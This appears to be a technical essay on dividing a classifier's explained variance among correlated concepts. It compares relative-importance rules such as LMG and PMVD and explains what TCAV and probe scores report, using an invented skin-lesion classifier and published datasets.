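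ruler = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 4.64 units = 56.6%

pen mark = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 3.56 units = 43.4%

These equal the LMG shares. The two rules agree for two predictors but generally differ for three or more. A related 1978 rule by Green, Carroll and DeSarbo divides the stand-ins' importance in proportion to squared regression coefficients instead of squared correlations. It also equals LMG for two predictors.

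The table collects the results for the original classifier and adds two variants, one with a correlation of −0.5 and one in which the network ignores the pen mark.

| Rule | Ruler | Pen mark | Pen mark if correlation is −0.5 | Pen mark if the network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, ruler first | 95.6% | 4.4% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sequential, pen mark first | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% | 64.0% |
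| LMG, relative weights | 56.6% | 43.4% | 12.5% | 32.0% |
| Squared CAR scores | 61.0% | 39.0% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Hoffman–Pratt | 68.3% | 31.7% | 0% | 0% |
| PMVD | 80.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0% |

### Computing cost and the accuracy of relative weights

LMG averages over all orders of the concepts, and ten concepts have 3,628,800 orders. But the R² that a concept adds depends only on which concepts came before it, not on their order, so LMG requires only one regression for each subset of the concepts. With p concepts there are 2^p subsets, or 1,024 for ten concepts and more than a billion for 30. PMVD takes even more computation because its weights differ between orders that begin with the same concepts.

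If the concepts fall into groups that are uncorrelated with each other, the auditor can divide each group's R² separately. Three such groups of ten concepts would take about 3,000 regressions, instead of about a billion for all thirty together.

Otherwise, the auditor can average over a random sample of orders. Bell and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features and describe how to sample quickly. They first compress the data to as many rows as there are features. This does not change the regressions, and the time per order afterwards does not depend on the number of images. One matrix factorisation then gives all the regressions along a given order. Some other kinds of model have exact shortcuts. *qshap* (2026) presents software that divides R² without sampling for gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. In an example with nine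 housing variables and 20,640 observations, it divides an R² of 0.765 and assigns 0.466 to median income.

Relative weights avoid the problem because they need only one matrix calculation, however many concepts there are. Grömping recommends them when there are too many variables for LMG. In *Variance-based importance measures for high-dimensional linear model via Johnson indices* (2025), Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon used them on house prices in Ames, Iowa, with 34 numerical variables, too many for either LMG or PMVD. They picked out the ten most influential variables and computed all the measures for those. But the calculation requires that no concept is an exact weighted sum of the others. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) describes a generalisation that works without this condition and gives the same results when the condition holds.

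Relative weights are a useful substitute for LMG only if the two give similar results. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, tested this in simulations with three to ten predictors, covering a much wider range of correlations and outcomes than earlier studies. With a total R² of 80%, relative weights typically differed from LMG by one to two percentage points. Even with ten predictors, the two rules ranked about 94% of predictor pairs in the same order.

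The simulations also showed that relative weights understate the strongest predictors and overstate the weakest when most predictors correlate strongly with each other. Each predictor then resembles all the stand-ins about equally, so it gets a similar mixture of their importance. Chang and Chen call this the leveling problem. To detect it, they look at the first principal component, the weighted sum of the predictors that captures the most of their variance. They advise caution when its variance is at least 1.5 × √p, where p is the number of predictors and each is standardised to a variance of 1. For ten concepts, that is about 47% of the total variance.

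One of their real datasets, with ratings of 324 employees on seven aspects of job performance, is above this threshold. LMG gives the strongest predictor of the overall rating 21.3% of the explained variance, and relative weights give it 19.1%. Communication skills rank fifth under LMG, with 13.5%, but third under relative weights, with 14.1%. These differences are small, but the middle predictors are so close together that an audit publishing only the ranking would report a different order depending on the method.

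The rule of Green and colleagues was closer to LMG in this dataset, but it has a different bias. In *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* (2026), Chang and Chen hold the predictors fixed and average each one's share over all possible outcomes. LMG gives every predictor the same average share, 1/p, whereas the rule of Green and colleagues gives a larger average share to the predictor that the others can best reproduce. Chang and Chen propose a corrected version that removes this bias and often comes closer to LMG than relative weights do when the first principal component is dominant.

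### The rules applied to real data

Grömping compares the rules on data from 182 Swiss provinces in 1888. The outcome is an index of fertility. The five predictors are infant mortality and the percentages of men working in agriculture, army draftees with the best mark in an exam, draftees with more than the minimum education, and Catholics. Together they explain 50.2% of the variance in fertility. The table gives each predictor's share of the explained variance.

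| Rule | Agriculture | Examination | Education | Catholic | Infant mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, left to right | 11.5% | 72.5% | 12.4% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Sequential, right to left | 3.6% | 2.6% | 73.8% | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| LMG | 6.1% | 38.7% | 45.9% | 8.5% | 0.8% |
| Relative weights | 6.5% | 36.1% | 47.7% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Green and colleagues | 2.0% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
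| Squared CAR scores | 6.3% | 34.2% | 51.1% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Hoffman–Pratt | 6.9% | 25.3% | 59.2% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| PMVD | 4.8% | 23.5% | 64.0% | 7.1% | 0.6% |

Changing only the order of entry moves Examination's share from 2.6%, when it enters after Education, to 72.5%, when it enters before. Most of the explained variance can therefore be credited to either predictor. Considered one at a time, the two look about equally important, since the LMG shares and joint contributions that Grömping reports imply that Examination alone would explain about 41% of the variance in fertility and Education alone about 42%.

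The six rules that don't depend on order all rank Education first and Examination second, but Education's share is 1.2 times Examination's under LMG and 2.7 times under PMVD. PMVD and Hoffman–Pratt, which put more weight on conditional importance, give more credit to Education, which has by far the largest unique share. The rule of Green and colleagues gives Examination a larger share than the other five rules do. This fits the bias that Chang and Chen describe, since Examination is the easiest predictor to reproduce from the others.

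All of these figures are for a regression with straight-line effects. Grömping notes that adding squared terms for Agriculture and Catholic raises R² by more than ten points and gives both predictors much larger shares. For Catholic, this change to the regression matters more than the choice among the six rules, across which its share ranges only from 5.3% to 9.0%.

### Classifiers and other non-linear outputs

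Even if a classifier's logit is a weighted sum of concepts, its final output, a probability or a yes-or-no decision, is not. Raising the logit from 0 to 2, for example, adds 38 percentage points to the probability of melanoma, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10. For such outputs, statisticians use generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum of the predictors through a curve. Logistic regression, the version for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the same curve that turns a logit into a probability.

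Averaging over orders still works in these models, but it needs a replacement for R². Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, set out what the replacement should do. It should never fall when a predictor enters, it should be 0 without predictors and 1 for a perfect fit, and its value should have a clear meaning. They recommend a measure called the Kullback–Leibler R². For yes-or-no outcomes it is

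R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the predictors) / (log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood is the sum, over all images, of the logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to the network's actual decision. Suppose a network flags half the images in an audit dataset. Without concepts, the regression gives every decision a probability of 0.5, and its log-likelihood is −0.693 per image. If the concepts let it give a probability of 0.8 to each actual decision, the log-likelihood rises to −0.223 per image, and R² is 1 − 0.223/0.693 = 0.68. For ordinary linear regression, the same general measure reduces to the usual R².

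Acemoglu and colleagues apply this to car insurance data with 13 predictors. A logistic regression for whether a customer made any claim in the past five years has an R² of 23.5%. Traffic violations contribute 16.1 percentage points (68.5% of the explained part), and the area where the customer lives contributes 5.8 (24.7%). A second regression, for the number of claims among customers who made at least one, has an R² of only 3.4%. The type of car accounts for 30% of that explained part, but only about 1% of the total variation. An audit that reports only shares of the explained part can similarly make a concept look important when it explains little of the total.

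Some software divides the log-likelihood itself, which gives the same ranking but figures that are hard to interpret. In the second insurance regression, the overall log-likelihood is −1,453, but the predictors' shares add up to 9.6. Auditors who want percentages can use the R package function *VIM*, which computes LMG and PMVD for logistic regression from the recommended kind of R².

Both rules also extend to outputs with no regression formula. In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) replace the R² of a group of inputs with the share of the output's variance that the best possible prediction from those inputs, linear or not, could explain. They use this share to study whether a system's output crosses a threshold, as when a river overflows. A classifier's yes-or-no decision has the same form.

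Suppose that the ruler and pen mark in the invented classifier follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and that the network flags every image whose logit is above 0. One concept alone then explains (2/π) × arcsin(r²) of the decision's variance, where r is its correlation with the logit. The ruler alone explains 81.1% and the pen mark alone 61.7%, while together they determine the decision completely. The ruler therefore adds 81.1 percentage points when counted first and 100 − 61.7 = 38.3 when counted second. Averaging the two gives it 59.7% of the decision's variance, compared with 56.6% of the logit's.

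The change is larger for PMVD's extension, called proportional marginal effects. It divides the variance of the decision in proportion to the unique shares, 38.3% and 18.9%, so the ruler gets 66.9% instead of 80%. The auditor changed only which output to explain, not the network or the images.

With more inputs, the two extensions can lead to different choices about which ones to keep. *Importance measures with dependent inputs* reports a test on a computer model of an optical filter with 13 layers, whose manufacturing errors are correlated at 0.95. The extension of LMG gave every layer between 5.8% and 10.9%, while proportional marginal effects ranged from 2.1% to 23.4% and put seven layers below 5%. A statistical approximation of the filter model had a predictive R² of 99.48% with all 13 layers and 98.79% without those seven.

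## Whether any rule is the correct one

There is a short argument that none of the allocation rules gives the uniquely correct shares:

1. When concepts correlate, the variance of the logit includes cross terms, each of which involves two concepts.
2. The network and the audit dataset determine how large each cross term is, but not how to divide it.
3. An auditor who wants one percentage per concept therefore has to impose some further requirement on the shares.
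4. Statisticians have proposed many such requirements, and no rule meets all of them.
5. Nothing about the network or the dataset shows which requirement to give up.
6. So no allocation is uniquely correct.

The first three steps follow from the formula for the variance. Most of the dispute is about whether some requirement is still compelling enough to establish one rule as correct.

### The requirements

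Grömping collects twelve requirements from the literature. Some are easy to meet, such as the demand that adding pure noise to the list should not change the relative importance of the other predictors. These are the ones that separate the rules:

- The shares add up to R².
- No share is negative.
- The order in which the auditor lists the concepts makes no difference.
- Exclusion: a concept with a coefficient of zero gets no share.
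- Inclusion: a concept with a nonzero coefficient gets some share.
- Two symmetry axioms by John Pratt, about what happens when an auditor redefines the concepts.

| Rule | Adds up to R² | No negative shares | Order makes no difference | Exclusion | Inclusion | Pratt's symmetry axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential entry | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Hoffman–Pratt | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
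| Squared CAR scores | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Relative weights | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| LMG | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| PMVD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The table follows Grömping's except in one entry. She lists squared CAR scores as meeting inclusion, but the invented classifier is a counterexample. If ruler and pen mark correlate at −0.8 and z₁ and z₂ are their uncorrelated stand-ins, then ruler = 0.894 z₁ − 0.447 z₂ and pen mark = −0.447 z₁ + 0.894 z₂. The logit, 2 × ruler + 1 × pen mark, is therefore 1.342 z₁ + 0 × z₂, so the pen mark's share is exactly 0 although its coefficient is 1.

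One of Pratt's axioms covers merging concepts. Suppose that logit = ruler + ink + hair and that each pair of these concepts correlates at 0.5. By symmetry, every rule that ignores order gives each concept a third. If the auditor then adds the ruler and ink values together and reports the sum as a single concept, "clinic marks", Pratt's axiom requires that concept to get two thirds. The Hoffman–Pratt rule does this, but LMG gives it 61.1% and PMVD gives it 75%. Under Pratt's other symmetry axiom, replacing the concepts in a group with equivalent ones, such as their sum and difference, must not change the group's importance relative to the rest.

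Grömping finds neither axiom convincing for correlated predictors, because redefining some predictors also changes their correlations with the others. The failure is still a nuisance for auditors, because they often have no good reason to label two narrow concepts instead of one broad one.

Otherwise, PMVD has the best record in the table. According to Grömping, it is the only known rule that satisfies exclusion and never gives a negative share. Whether it is the right rule depends on how much exclusion matters.

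### A concept that the network ignores

Suppose the network uses only concept A, so that logit = A, and the auditor also labels concept B, which has a correlation of r with A. A alone explains all the variance in the logit, and B alone explains r² of it. B therefore adds r² if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its LMG share is the average of the two, r²/2. That is 4.5% for a correlation of 0.3, 12.5% for 0.5, 32% for 0.8, and nearly 50% for a near-copy. PMVD gives B no credit in any of these cases.

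In ISIC 2019, the labels for rulers and ink cannot correlate at more than about 0.40, so LMG would give an ink label that the network ignores at most 8% of the credit. But the share that goes to ignored labels grows with the number of labels. If an auditor adds nine near-copies of "ruler" to a list and the network uses only the ruler, LMG gives about 90% of the credit to labels the network ignores.

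*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) reports that this behaviour is nicknamed "Shapley's joke". Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, call it undesirable and show that it also occurs when the coefficient is small but not zero. In their example, the output is x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, and x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. LMG's extension to non-linear models gives x₃ 20.3% of the variance, while PMVD's extension gives it 0.00005%.

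Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, derive the same r²/2 but defend the Shapley value. When two inputs determine each other exactly, the output is as much a function of one as of the other, so Owen and Prieur find it reasonable that both get the same share, however different the coefficients are.

No rule based only on labels and logits can satisfy exclusion and also change continuously as the correlation between two concepts approaches 1. If one network uses only the ruler and another uses only the pen mark, exclusion gives the pen mark 0% of the credit in the first network and 100% in the second at every correlation below 1. At a correlation of exactly 1, the labels are identical and both networks return the same logits, so the rule has to give each concept 50%. Grömping notes that LMG approaches equal shares continuously and that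 PMVD does not.

The jump matters in practice because the two labels might differ in only ten images of an audit dataset, and those ten would then determine which concept gets all the credit.

### Feldman's case and Grömping's reply

Feldman (2007) objects in *A Theory of Attribution* that LMG can make a factor appear important merely because it correlates with the factors in the true model. In his view, exclusion keeps the shares as close to statistical significance as correlated predictors allow.

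He also proves that only LMG and PMVD meet three conditions on the weight a rule gives to each order of entry, which he treats as a probability. The concepts' names must make no difference, adding an unrelated concept must leave the probabilities of the other concepts' orders unchanged, and an order's likelihood must be a sum or a product of separate terms. Adding exclusion to these conditions leaves only PMVD. Adding a strong form of inclusion instead, under which a concept that adds anything in any order must get some credit, leaves only LMG. For example, a pen mark that the network ignores adds 64% when it enters before the ruler, so it must get a share under strong inclusion but none under exclusion.

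Feldman applies both rules to a 1969 magazine survey of 601 married people. One regression uses seven factors, including age and years married, to predict how happy people rated their marriages. Age and years married correlate at 0.78, and the coefficient of age is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But LMG gives age 19.9% of the explained variance and years married 35.1%, while PMVD gives them 4.3% and 58.5%. If the analyst drops age, the share LMG gives years married rises to 51%, which Feldman takes as a sign that LMG is sensitive to the list of factors.

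But only older people can have been married for a long time, so age could affect happiness through the length of the marriage and still have a coefficient of zero. In her reply, Grömping considers this kind of case by describing two causal models that lead to the same regression, in which one predictor has a zero coefficient. In one model, this predictor influences the outcome through the other predictors, and she sees no reason why its share should be zero. In the other, it has no influence on the outcome, and a share of zero is far more reasonable. Since an analyst can't tell from the regression which model is true, she rejects exclusion as a general requirement for causal questions but accepts it for prediction.

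Feldman answers that an analyst who knows the causal order can calculate the indirect effect explicitly. If B affects the outcome through A, the share of the outcome's variance that B explains indirectly is the R² of A on B times the R² of the outcome on A. When A determines the outcome completely, this share is r². LMG assigns r²/2 to B, which is halfway between the r² that B would get if it worked through A and the 0 that B would get if it had no influence. LMG's answer is therefore a compromise between two causal models, at most one of which is true.

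### Does the reply hold for a trained network?

Grömping's reply depends on not knowing what causes what. But when a network computes its logit from an image, an auditor knows that a concept can affect the logit only by changing the image, and that the logit can't affect the concepts.

If a network uses only the ruler, changing the ink alone would not change its logit, because drawing ink on the skin does not put a ruler into the photograph. The ink label correlates with the logit because doctors tend to use ink and rulers on the same moles. For this network, giving the ink a 32% share would be misleading, and the correct share is 0.

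The reply still applies to concepts that cause other concepts on the list. Suppose that a scanner setting affects the brightness of X-ray images, that the two correlate at 0.8 for this reason alone, and that the network responds only to brightness. The setting then has a coefficient of zero, because images with the same brightness get the same logit. But changing the setting would change the brightness and therefore the logit, and variation in the setting produces 64% of the logit's variance. Exclusion gives the setting a share of zero, which is right if the question is whether the network responds to the setting apart from brightness. If a hospital wants to know how much of the logit's variance comes from its scanner settings, the right share is 64%, and LMG's 32% is wrong for both questions.

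A claim about reliance concerns a change in one concept alone, so exclusion is a reasonable requirement for it, despite Grömping's reply. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, associates LMG with explanation and PMVD with prediction, partly because LMG allows for more causal structures. This is a weaker reason for auditors to use LMG, even though they want to explain a network, because much of the causal uncertainty that LMG allows for is absent when explaining a network's response to an image.

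However, exclusion refers to a coefficient in the auditor's regression, and that regression may not describe the network correctly. If a ruler raises the logit for pale skin and lowers it equally for dark skin, its coefficient can be zero although the network relies on it in every image. A concept the network doesn't use can also get credit when the one it does use is missing from the list. If logit = 2 × ruler and the auditor has labelled only the ink, the ink gets a coefficient of 1.6 and every rule credits it with 64%.

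Estimated coefficients are almost never exactly zero. Cho and Joseph therefore first select the inputs that seem to affect the output, set the shares of all others to zero, and then apply PMVD's extension to the selected inputs. If the selection wrongly drops an input, that input gets no credit.

### Pratt's measure and negative shares

The Hoffman–Pratt rule also meets exclusion, but Grömping and others reject it because it can give negative shares, such as the pen mark's −33% at a correlation of −0.8. Owen and Prieur make a related objection to another measure that can turn negative. An input that the function ignores gets an importance of zero, so it ranks above an input that the function uses but that has negative importance. In the skin example, a body-hair label that the network ignores would rank above the pen mark.

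In a regression for the frequency of infidelity in Feldman's survey data, the Hoffman–Pratt rule gives age a share of −10.3% and years married 38.9%. LMG and PMVD give age between 4% and 6%, and years married between 20% and 24%. When Feldman removes age from the regression, the Hoffman–Pratt share of years married falls to 25%, close to what LMG and PMVD gave it with age included.

Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018) reply in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* that Grömping's criticism has several flaws. They argue that only Pratt's measure, of all those in her review, has both a theoretically based definition of importance and a simple method of estimation and inference. Pratt did derive his measure from axioms, whereas Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed LMG without such a basis. But an axiomatic derivation is only as convincing as its axioms, and Grömping disputes two of Pratt's.

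A negative share means that a concept makes the logits less spread out on this dataset. At a correlation of −0.8, the variance of the logit is 1.8, but it would be 4 without the pen-mark term in the formula. The pen-mark term lowers the variance because images with more ink tend to have less ruler, so the two terms partly cancel out. This doesn't make the pen mark less important to the network than a concept with no effect, so an auditor could report the share as a contribution to the spread but should not rank concepts by it.

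### What Shapley's axioms leave open

Supporters of LMG also appeal to axioms. Owen and Prieur call four properties of the Shapley value very compelling: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's shares from the two are added too.

These axioms don't select LMG, because they apply only after someone has decided what each group of concepts is worth. LMG uses the variance explained by a new regression on just the concepts in the group. One could instead keep the original formula and use the variance of the group's own terms in it. In the original example, where the correlation is 0.8, the ruler is then worth 2² = 4, the pen mark 1² = 1, and both together 8.2. The ruler adds 4 if it comes first and 7.2 if it comes second, which averages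 to 5.6, the same as its Hoffman–Pratt share. Owen and Prieur give the general result for sums of correlated variables, so the Hoffman–Pratt rule is a Shapley value just as LMG is, and they point out that its shares can be negative.

The same choice explains why LMG can satisfy the axiom about players who add nothing and still violate exclusion. An ignored pen mark contributes nothing to the formula, but it improves a regression that leaves out the ruler.

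Verdinelli and Wasserman object that most of these regressions on subsets of the predictors fit the data badly and nobody would use them, so it is unclear why they should affect a predictor's importance. An auditor with 30 concepts would normally report only the regression that includes all 30. Verdinelli and Wasserman mention weighting the smaller regressions by how well they predict. PMVD already does something similar, since it favours orders that reach a high R² early.

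*Feature Importance*, their later paper, also objects that a Shapley share ten times as large as another does not clearly mean that the predictor is ten times as important, whereas the loss from dropping a predictor has a definite meaning. They also doubt that importance should add up to a total. Their own axioms drop this requirement and make a predictor's importance in a linear model equal to its squared coefficient. These scores are never negative and meet both exclusion and inclusion. The ruler scores 4 and the pen mark scores 1, which leaves 3.2 of the 8.2 units unassigned at a correlation of 0.8. Many of the conflicts among the requirements arise only because auditors want the shares to add up.

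### Whether relative importance matters

In 1990 the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg published a short article titled "The unimportance of relative importance". According to Grömping, critics have repeatedly called measures of relative importance unimportant or lacking in theory. She agrees that they are crude and that a detailed causal model is far more useful, but thinks they can still give researchers ideas when no such model is available.

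The criticism matters most when someone wants to act on the shares. Suppose a clinic bans rulers from its photographs and nothing else changes. In the original example, the variance of the logit falls from 8.2 to 1, or by 88%. If the clinic bans pen marks instead, the variance falls to 4, or by 51%. Both figures are correct for the question, but they add up to 139%, so no rule whose shares sum to 100% could produce both. In practice the figures might still be wrong, because doctors who can't use rulers may make more pen marks. Grömping warns that any intervention can change the correlations among the predictors as well as the predictor it targets.

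She thinks it safe to predict that statisticians will never agree on a unique allocation for correlated predictors, and says there may not even be one accepted definition of importance. For now, she recommends LMG with joint contributions, or PMVD for researchers who prefer a conditional view. Her advice is about good conventions and is compatible with the argument that no allocation is uniquely correct.

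### When concepts interact

Dividing credit faces obstacles besides correlation. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because one law gives the gravitational force and another the electrical force. The logit 2 × ruler + 1 × pen mark is similar, since an auditor can calculate each term separately for any one image.

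Suppose the logit is 2 if an image contains both a ruler and a pen mark, and 0 otherwise. In an image with both, removing either one lowers the logit by 2, so the two effects add up to 4 although the logit is only 2. The logit depends on the product of two yes-or-no concepts, so there is no separate ruler term to calculate. This would be true even if rulers and pen marks were unrelated.

The variance has the same problem. Suppose that half the images have rulers, a tenth have ink, and the two are independent. The ruler label alone explains 5.3% of the variance in the logit, and the ink label alone explains 47.4%. The other 47.4% comes from the interaction, and explaining it requires both labels. When concepts are independent, LMG's extension divides their interaction equally among them, as Owen and Prieur show, so the ruler gets 28.9% and the ink 71.1%. PMVD's extension gives them 35.7% and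 64.3%. The two rules always agreed in the linear examples when the concepts were uncorrelated, but they disagree here because of the interaction.

If half the images had ink and a tenth had rulers, the figures would be reversed, though the network would be the same. In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point about attempts to divide the variation in a trait between genes and environment. *Diversity and its causes* recounts his argument that the result depends on which genotypes and environments are present in the population. *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* attributes to him the stronger view that nobody can truly partition the variation among its causes.

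Not all philosophers accept this criticism. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) contrasts Lewontin with Neven Sesardic, who defends causal readings of such figures, and suggests that they disagree partly because they mean different things by genetic causation. In the classifier example, however, we know exactly what the network does. Its logit is 2 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. An auditor can state that rule directly or report the interaction's 47.4% as a separate item.

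## What probes and concept activation vectors report when concepts are correlated

The allocation rules all start from regressions of the logit on the labels of several concepts. Probes and concept activation vectors (CAVs) instead use the network's internal activations, and auditors normally compute them for one concept at a time. When they compute a score for the ruler, they don't use the labels for ink and body hair, so the calculation cannot directly separate the ruler from concepts that tend to appear with it.

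### How auditors compute the scores

To get a probe score for "ruler", an auditor trains a linear classifier on images with and without rulers. The classifier multiplies each number in the layer's representation of an image by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "ruler" if the sum is high enough. The score is the classifier's accuracy on images not used in training. Accuracy can be misleading unless the two groups are the same size. For example, only 2.5% of the images in ISIC 2019 contain ink, so a classifier that always predicted "no ink" would be right 97.5% of the time.

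*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) compared such accuracies across the layers of an image network. Colours were easy to read from every layer, while objects and people became easier to read from later ones.

The same paper introduced the CAV, a direction in a layer's representation that stands for a concept. Kim and colleagues use the weights of the linear classifier as the CAV because they give the direction in which the classifier's sum for "ruler" rises fastest. A simpler method subtracts the average representation of the images without rulers from the average for the images with them.

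A CAV does not yet involve the network's output. Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, adds this in three steps:

1. For one image of a class, such as melanoma, the auditor computes how fast the logit rises with each number in the representation.
2. The auditor multiplies each of these slopes by the matching number in the CAV and adds up the products. The result is the sensitivity, the rate at which the logit changes as the representation moves along the CAV.
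3. The auditor repeats this for every image of the class. The TCAV score is the fraction of images with a positive sensitivity.

For example, if a layer had two numbers with slopes of 3 and −1, and the CAV were (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. The image would count the same towards the TCAV score as an image with a sensitivity of 0.001.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They accept a concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5.

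### Sensitivity and marginal importance

To see what correlation does to these scores, suppose that a layer of the invented skin classifier contains only the two concepts:

h = ruler × a₁ + pen mark × a₂

The representation h moves in direction a₁ when an image shows more ruler and in direction a₂ when it shows more ink. The logit rises by b₁ = 2 per unit of ruler and b₂ = 1 per unit of ink. Both concepts are standardised, and their correlation is r = 0.8.

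Since images with one standard deviation more ruler have, on average, r standard deviations more ink, their representations differ on average by a₁ + r × a₂. This is the direction of the ruler's CAV if the auditor subtracts one group's mean from the other's. Moving along it changes the logit by

sensitivity = b₁ + r × b₂

which is 2.8 for the ruler and, by the same reasoning, 2.6 for the pen mark. These are the covariances of the two concepts with the logit, the same figures that gave their marginal importance of 95.6% and 82.4%. If the network ignored the pen mark, its sensitivity would be r × b₁ = 1.6 instead of 0.

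The result does not require a layer with only two concepts. Whenever the logit is a weighted sum of a layer's numbers, as it is at the last layer of DenseNet-121, the sensitivity along the difference of means is the average logit of the images with the concept minus the average logit of those without it. An auditor could calculate that from the labels and logits alone, without looking inside the network. (Rescaling the CAV to length 1, as Kim and colleagues do, changes the size of the sensitivity but not its sign.)

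The TCAV score then ignores the size of the sensitivity and uses only its sign. With a linear logit, the slopes are the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. The ruler and the pen mark both score 1 in the original classifier, and both still score 1 if the network ignores the pen mark. Even a correlation of 0.01 would give the ignored pen mark a score of 1, given enough images to estimate the CAV precisely. In the original classifier, a correlation of −0.8 would make the pen mark's sensitivity 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and its TCAV score 0. An auditor would conclude that ink counts against melanoma, although adding ink raises the logit.

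In earlier layers the slopes usually vary between images, so TCAV scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but a concept the network ignores can still get the same score as a correlated concept it uses. Suppose the layer has the same form as before, strengthening the ruler concept raises the logit for 90% of the melanoma images, and the network ignores ink. For every image, the sensitivity to ink is r times the sensitivity to the ruler, so at any positive correlation ink gets the ruler's TCAV score of 0.9.

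A probe's accuracy does not depend on b₁ and b₂. A linear probe can recover both concepts perfectly from this layer as long as a₁ and a₂ point in different directions. If the layer contained only the ruler, a probe for ink would still explain 0.8² = 64% of the variance in ink. A probe does measure marginal importance in one case, when the auditor trains it on the logit itself, because a squared correlation is the same whichever variable predicts the other.

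### CAVs from a regression

The derivation so far computes the CAV as a difference of means. A CAV taken from a regression or a classifier behaves differently, because the fitted weights can compensate for the other concept even though the fit does not use that concept's labels. Whether this helps depends on how the layer arranges the concepts.

Compare two layers with two numbers each. In layer A, the numbers are ruler and pen mark. In layer B, they are ruler + pen mark and pen mark. Both layers contain the same information, and both can lead to the same logit:

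from layer A: 2 × first + 1 × second

from layer B: 2 × first − 1 × second

A regression that predicts the ruler from layer A needs only the first number, so its weights, and hence the CAV, are (1, 0). Moving along this CAV raises the logit by 2, the correct coefficient. To predict the ruler from layer B, the regression subtracts the second number from the first, so the CAV is (1, −1) and the sensitivity is 2 + 1 = 3. For the pen mark, layer B gives a CAV of (0, 1) and a sensitivity of −1, which has the wrong sign. This is because raising only the second number in layer B by one means adding one unit of ink and removing one unit of ruler to keep their sum the same, which changes the logit by 1 − 2 = −1.

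| | Ruler | Pen mark | Pen mark if the network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing the concept alone | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitivity, difference of means, both layers | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity, regression CAV, layer A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitivity, regression CAV, layer B | 3 | −1 | −2 |

Except by coincidence, the regression CAV recovers the coefficient only if a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, as in layer A. An auditor has no guarantee that a trained network meets these conditions.

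Even in layer A, the result is exact only for a plain regression on a layer without noise. Auditors often use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.36 times the sum of the squared weights, the ruler's CAV in layer A points along a₁ + 0.4 × a₂, halfway between the perfect direction and the difference of means. As the penalty grows, the 0.4 approaches 0.8, its value in the difference of means. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that a heavily penalised ridge regression generally gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means. They also show that FastCAV, a recent method that subtracts the mean of all the images from the mean of the concept images, gives exactly the same direction as the difference of means, with a different length.

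Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) recommend the difference of means in *Navigating Neural Space* to avoid the kind of error seen in layer B. If something unrelated to the concept disturbs the layer, a classifier can separate the two groups of images better by subtracting the disturbance, and its weights then point partly along the disturbance. The difference of means avoids this because an unrelated disturbance has the same average in both groups and cancels out.

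They tested this on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated bird images. They defined ten classes, each by one body part, such as a type of wing or beak, and chose all the other parts at random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. CAVs computed from the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks, while CAVs from classifiers did so for only one.

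In another test, Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into some of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 so that a network would learn to use the timestamps. They then retrained the network to make its logit insensitive to the timestamp's CAV. Before retraining, 62% of the relevance in a pixel-level explanation fell on the timestamp. Retraining reduced this to 26% when the CAV was the difference of means, but only to 55% when it came from a support vector machine, the classifier most often used to compute CAVs.

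However, the proof by Pahde and colleagues that noise cancels out assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label. Ink that correlates with the ruler violates this assumption. Its average is higher in the images with rulers, so it does not cancel out and leaves the r × a₂ term in the derivation. The FunnyBirds test could not reveal this problem because its other parts were random. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated directions to future work. The difference of means is therefore a good choice when the noise is unrelated to the concept, but it makes the sensitivity a marginal score.

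### Evidence from trained networks

The original TCAV paper contains a hint of the effect. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes. They suggest this may reflect the ties and suits CEOs wear.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested the effect with generated images of simple shapes in different colours and textures. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together.

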